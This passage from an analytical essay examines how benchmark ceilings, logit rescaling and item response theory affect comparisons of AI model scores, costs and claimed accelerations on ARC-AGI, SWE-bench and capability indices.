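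The gap more than triples in percentage points between the first test and the second, but in logits it grows from 2.1 to 2.7, an increase well within the margin of error for tests of 100 and 120 tasks. So most of the apparent widening between those two tests comes from the percentage scale. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 is larger on either measure, even with the standard harness, though some of it comes from the squared scoring.

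The 100% score on ARC-AGI-3 is also a ceiling. A model reaches it by finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra already needed about half as many actions as that baseline, and a successor that needed a quarter would score almost no higher. The ceiling is still well above the average human tester's score, which was about 48% on the public games according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*.

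### Why ten models scored exactly 98.5%

If the ten models had missed tasks at random, at an average rate of 1.5%, their scores would have varied by about a point either way, and about two of them would have reached 100%. Their scores were identical, which suggests that all ten fail on the same items.

The 19 highest ARC-AGI-1 scores on the list all end in .5, ranging from 94.5% to 98.5%. With 100 tasks, this pattern would appear if every leading model lost half the credit on the same task, presumably one that asks for two output grids. The best models, at 98.5%, would then have failed one other task completely.

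Those items may be very hard, ambiguous, or wrong in the answer key. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that errors in a benchmark can hold scores below 100%. ARC Prize reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks and together solved all of them, but commercial models are tested on a different set. Nobody outside ARC Prize can check the hidden answers.

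Whatever the cause, the practical maximum seems to be 98.5%, which makes the first row of the table unreliable. If GPT-6.2 solved everything that current models can solve, its true lead over Haiku could be much larger than 2.1 logits. Measured against a maximum of 98.5%, its score is perfect and the gap in logits is infinite, as it is on ARC-AGI-3.

### How a flat frontier inflates the fall in cost

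In the straight-line model, the cost of a fixed score falls by a factor of 10^(v/b) a year, where v is the number of points that scores at a fixed cost rise each year and b is the number of points gained by spending ten times as much. A flatter frontier has a smaller b, which makes the cost fall faster. Near a test's maximum, this can happen even as progress slows. If v and b are both 15, the cost falls tenfold a year, but if v drops to 2 and b to 1, it falls a hundredfold.

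A test ceiling makes the cost decline steeper only if it shrinks the gain from spending more than the gain from better models. A ceiling that only compresses the scores shrinks both gains by the same factor. If each gain drops from 15 points to 1.5, for example, the cost still falls tenfold.

Each model's own curve tends to level off as it reasons for longer, as ARC Prize notes on its leaderboard. A buyer pays a lot for the last point or two from an old model, so the cost of that score can easily fall sharply when a slightly better model reaches it at a low effort setting. This effect largely explains the 390-fold fall in cost between o3-preview and GPT-5.2 Pro. It may also have contributed to the unusually fast fall in cost that Gundlach and colleagues found among the highest GPQA scores.

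Luck also has a bigger effect on a flat frontier. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for 91 cents and 92.5% for $2.33, a difference of one task, while the standard error at that level is almost three tasks. If a rival at 91 cents happens to solve one more task, the cost of scoring 92.5% falls by a factor of 2.6, although the technology may be no better. A frontier keeps lucky results and drops unlucky ones, so the cost of a near-maximum score will drift down as more cheap models are tested.

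### Stretching the scale or replacing the test

Converting scores to logits undoes some of the compression near the ceiling. In October 2025, Haiku 4.5 scored 48% on ARC-AGI-1, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5*. A year later, Haiku 5.5 scored 41 points more. Over about the same period, the record rose 8 points, from GPT-5.2 Pro's 90.5% to 98.5%. Haiku's gain was about five times the record's in points, but in logits Haiku gained 2.2 and the record at least 1.9.

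But the logit also magnifies noise at both ends of the scale. On a test of 100 tasks, going from 98 to 99 correct adds 0.70 logits, about 18 times as much as going from 50 to 51. At the other end, ARC Prize lists GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. These scores are 0.87 logits apart, a slightly larger gap than between 50% and 70%. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite logit.

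A harder test can show differences that the old one hides, but it starts a new series of scores, as each revision of the Artificial Analysis index did. The blogger datamager considers a test used up once the best models are expected to score above 90%, and recommends that the index keep at least three tests whose difficulty exceeds the ability of frontier models. The index had only two such tests after GPT-5.6 was released.

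ARC-AGI-2 scores are also nearing the test's ceiling. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 competition, and that the winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous winner. The foundation aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. If it is hard enough to be useful, most cheap models will probably score near zero again at first.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

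Item response theory, used in school testing for decades, links an old test to a new one through the people or models that took both. If a model that did well on other tests scores 15% on a new one, the method attributes the low score to the new test's difficulty. Artificial Analysis uses it for its Progress Index, and Ho and colleagues developed a version that Epoch AI now uses for its Capabilities Index.

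Their formula is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when C = D. The slope α is high when the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then turns many failures into successes.

Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an easy benchmark with D = 0 and α = 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93%. On a harder one with D = 2.5 and α = 4, it predicts 3% and 65%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 points on the easy benchmark and 62 on the harder one.

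Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models provide little overlap between tests. The data can't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, because the predictions stay the same if every C and D shifts by the same amount, or if every C and D is doubled and every α is halved. They therefore gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year.

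The method works less well when nearly all the scores on a test are close to the minimum or maximum. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where hardly any model had scored well. The method also can't separate models that tie on every test. datamager's index, built the same way from Artificial Analysis' scores, put Kimi K3 only 54 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which is equivalent to one to two months of progress. The harder tests that Artificial Analysis adopted in October showed a much wider gap between the best model and the best open-weight one.

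To look for acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the capabilities of the leading models and estimated the date of the break from the data. They counted an acceleration if the later slope was at least twice the earlier one. In simulations where progress doubled in speed, the method detected the change within two to three months at a moderate level of noise. It took longer if only a quarter of the models had sped up. In simulations without any acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. If the probability of a speed-up was 50% beforehand, a positive result would therefore raise it to only about 72%, even if the method never missed a real one.

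On the real data, the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which is just below the threshold. The break is in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Because this framework measures capability without regard to price, the result applies only to the leading models, whatever they cost to run.

### The missing unit

Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that none of these scales has a natural unit. A thermometer's degrees represent equal steps, but nobody has shown that a rise from 1.6 to 2.1 on a capability index is the same improvement as one from 2.1 to 2.6. Scores can rank models, but any claim about acceleration also compares the sizes of gains, which depend on the formula that turns scores into capabilities.

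Lewis notes that the S-shaped curve is a convention and that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data equally well. Suppose a model's score rises from 27% to 50% in one year and to 88% in the next. The second gain is twice the first on the S-curve and 1.65 times the first on the straight line.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule gives a more extreme example. Suppose a model takes four times as many actions as the human baseline, twice as many a year later, and the same number a year after that. The model halves its number of actions each year, a steady rate of progress, but its squared score rises from 6% to 25% to 100%, so the second gain is four times the first. Without the squaring, the score would rise from 25% to 50% to 100%, and the second gain would be twice the first.

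Lewis also questions the acceleration of 2024, because the index may have tilted toward what reasoning models do well. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The new benchmarks' slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. METR's task set also combines two kinds of tasks, very short software actions and longer tasks, and progress seems to speed up as models move from the first kind to the second. WeirdML, a single test without such a mix, showed no acceleration.

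This explanation is plausible, and it accounts for the April break at least as well as the arrival of reasoning models does. Lewis concedes that it is far from conclusive, because the formula includes a slope for each benchmark to correct for such differences. The correction works if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, which nobody has established. The 2024 speed-up in record capabilities is therefore less certain than the agreement between several indices suggests.

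### What survives a change of scale

Changing the score scale leaves the models in the same order, so it can't change which models are on the frontier, what a given score costs, or when a model first reached that score. It also can't change how quickly that cost falls. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost of scoring 69% fell far faster in the second half-year than in the first, and this is true on any scale that keeps the models in order. The finding still depends on the score level chosen and on luck.

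Dates give another comparison that needs no unit. The table shows how long before Haiku 5.5's release the record had passed Haiku's score.

| Test | Points behind GPT-6.2 | Months behind the record |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 9.5 | at least 10 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 34.5 | about 5 to 10 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 97.2 | about 3 |

Measuring Haiku's lag in months instead of points reverses the order of the tests. Haiku is furthest behind in points on ARC-AGI-3 but the fewest months behind there, because the leaders went from 8% to nearly 100% in under two months. A lag in months measures only past progress, so it can't predict when a small model will reach 100%. But if the lag on one test lengthens over time, cheap models are falling behind regardless of how the scores are scaled.

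Analysts can also compare how long different models took to cross the same range of scores. On ARC-AGI-2, the record rose from about 3% in April 2025 to above 61% by spring 2026. Anthropic's Haiku models went from 4% to 61% in the year to October 2026. These small models crossed the range about as fast as the record did, roughly half a year later.

Claims that scores at a fixed price rose faster depend much more on the choice of scale. Two successive gains cover neighbouring parts of the scale, so unless one gain is zero, stretching the first part or squeezing the second can make them equal. At 5 cents a task on SWE-bench Verified, the best score didn't change in one period and then jumped in the next, which is an acceleration on every scale. At 30 cents, the score rose by 6 points and then 21, and only a strange scale would make those gains equal, so that finding is fairly safe. At about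 $2 a task on ARC-AGI-2, the two gains were so close in logits that a slightly different curve could reverse their order.

Score gains are even weaker evidence that expensive models accelerated more than cheap ones. That claim compares how the rate of improvement changed in two different parts of the scale, and ceilings and floors distort those parts in opposite directions.

Measuring the cost of reaching a fixed score avoids these problems, but it can miss a real speed-up if v and b rise together. Detecting such a speed-up requires a scale on which the sizes of gains can be meaningfully compared.
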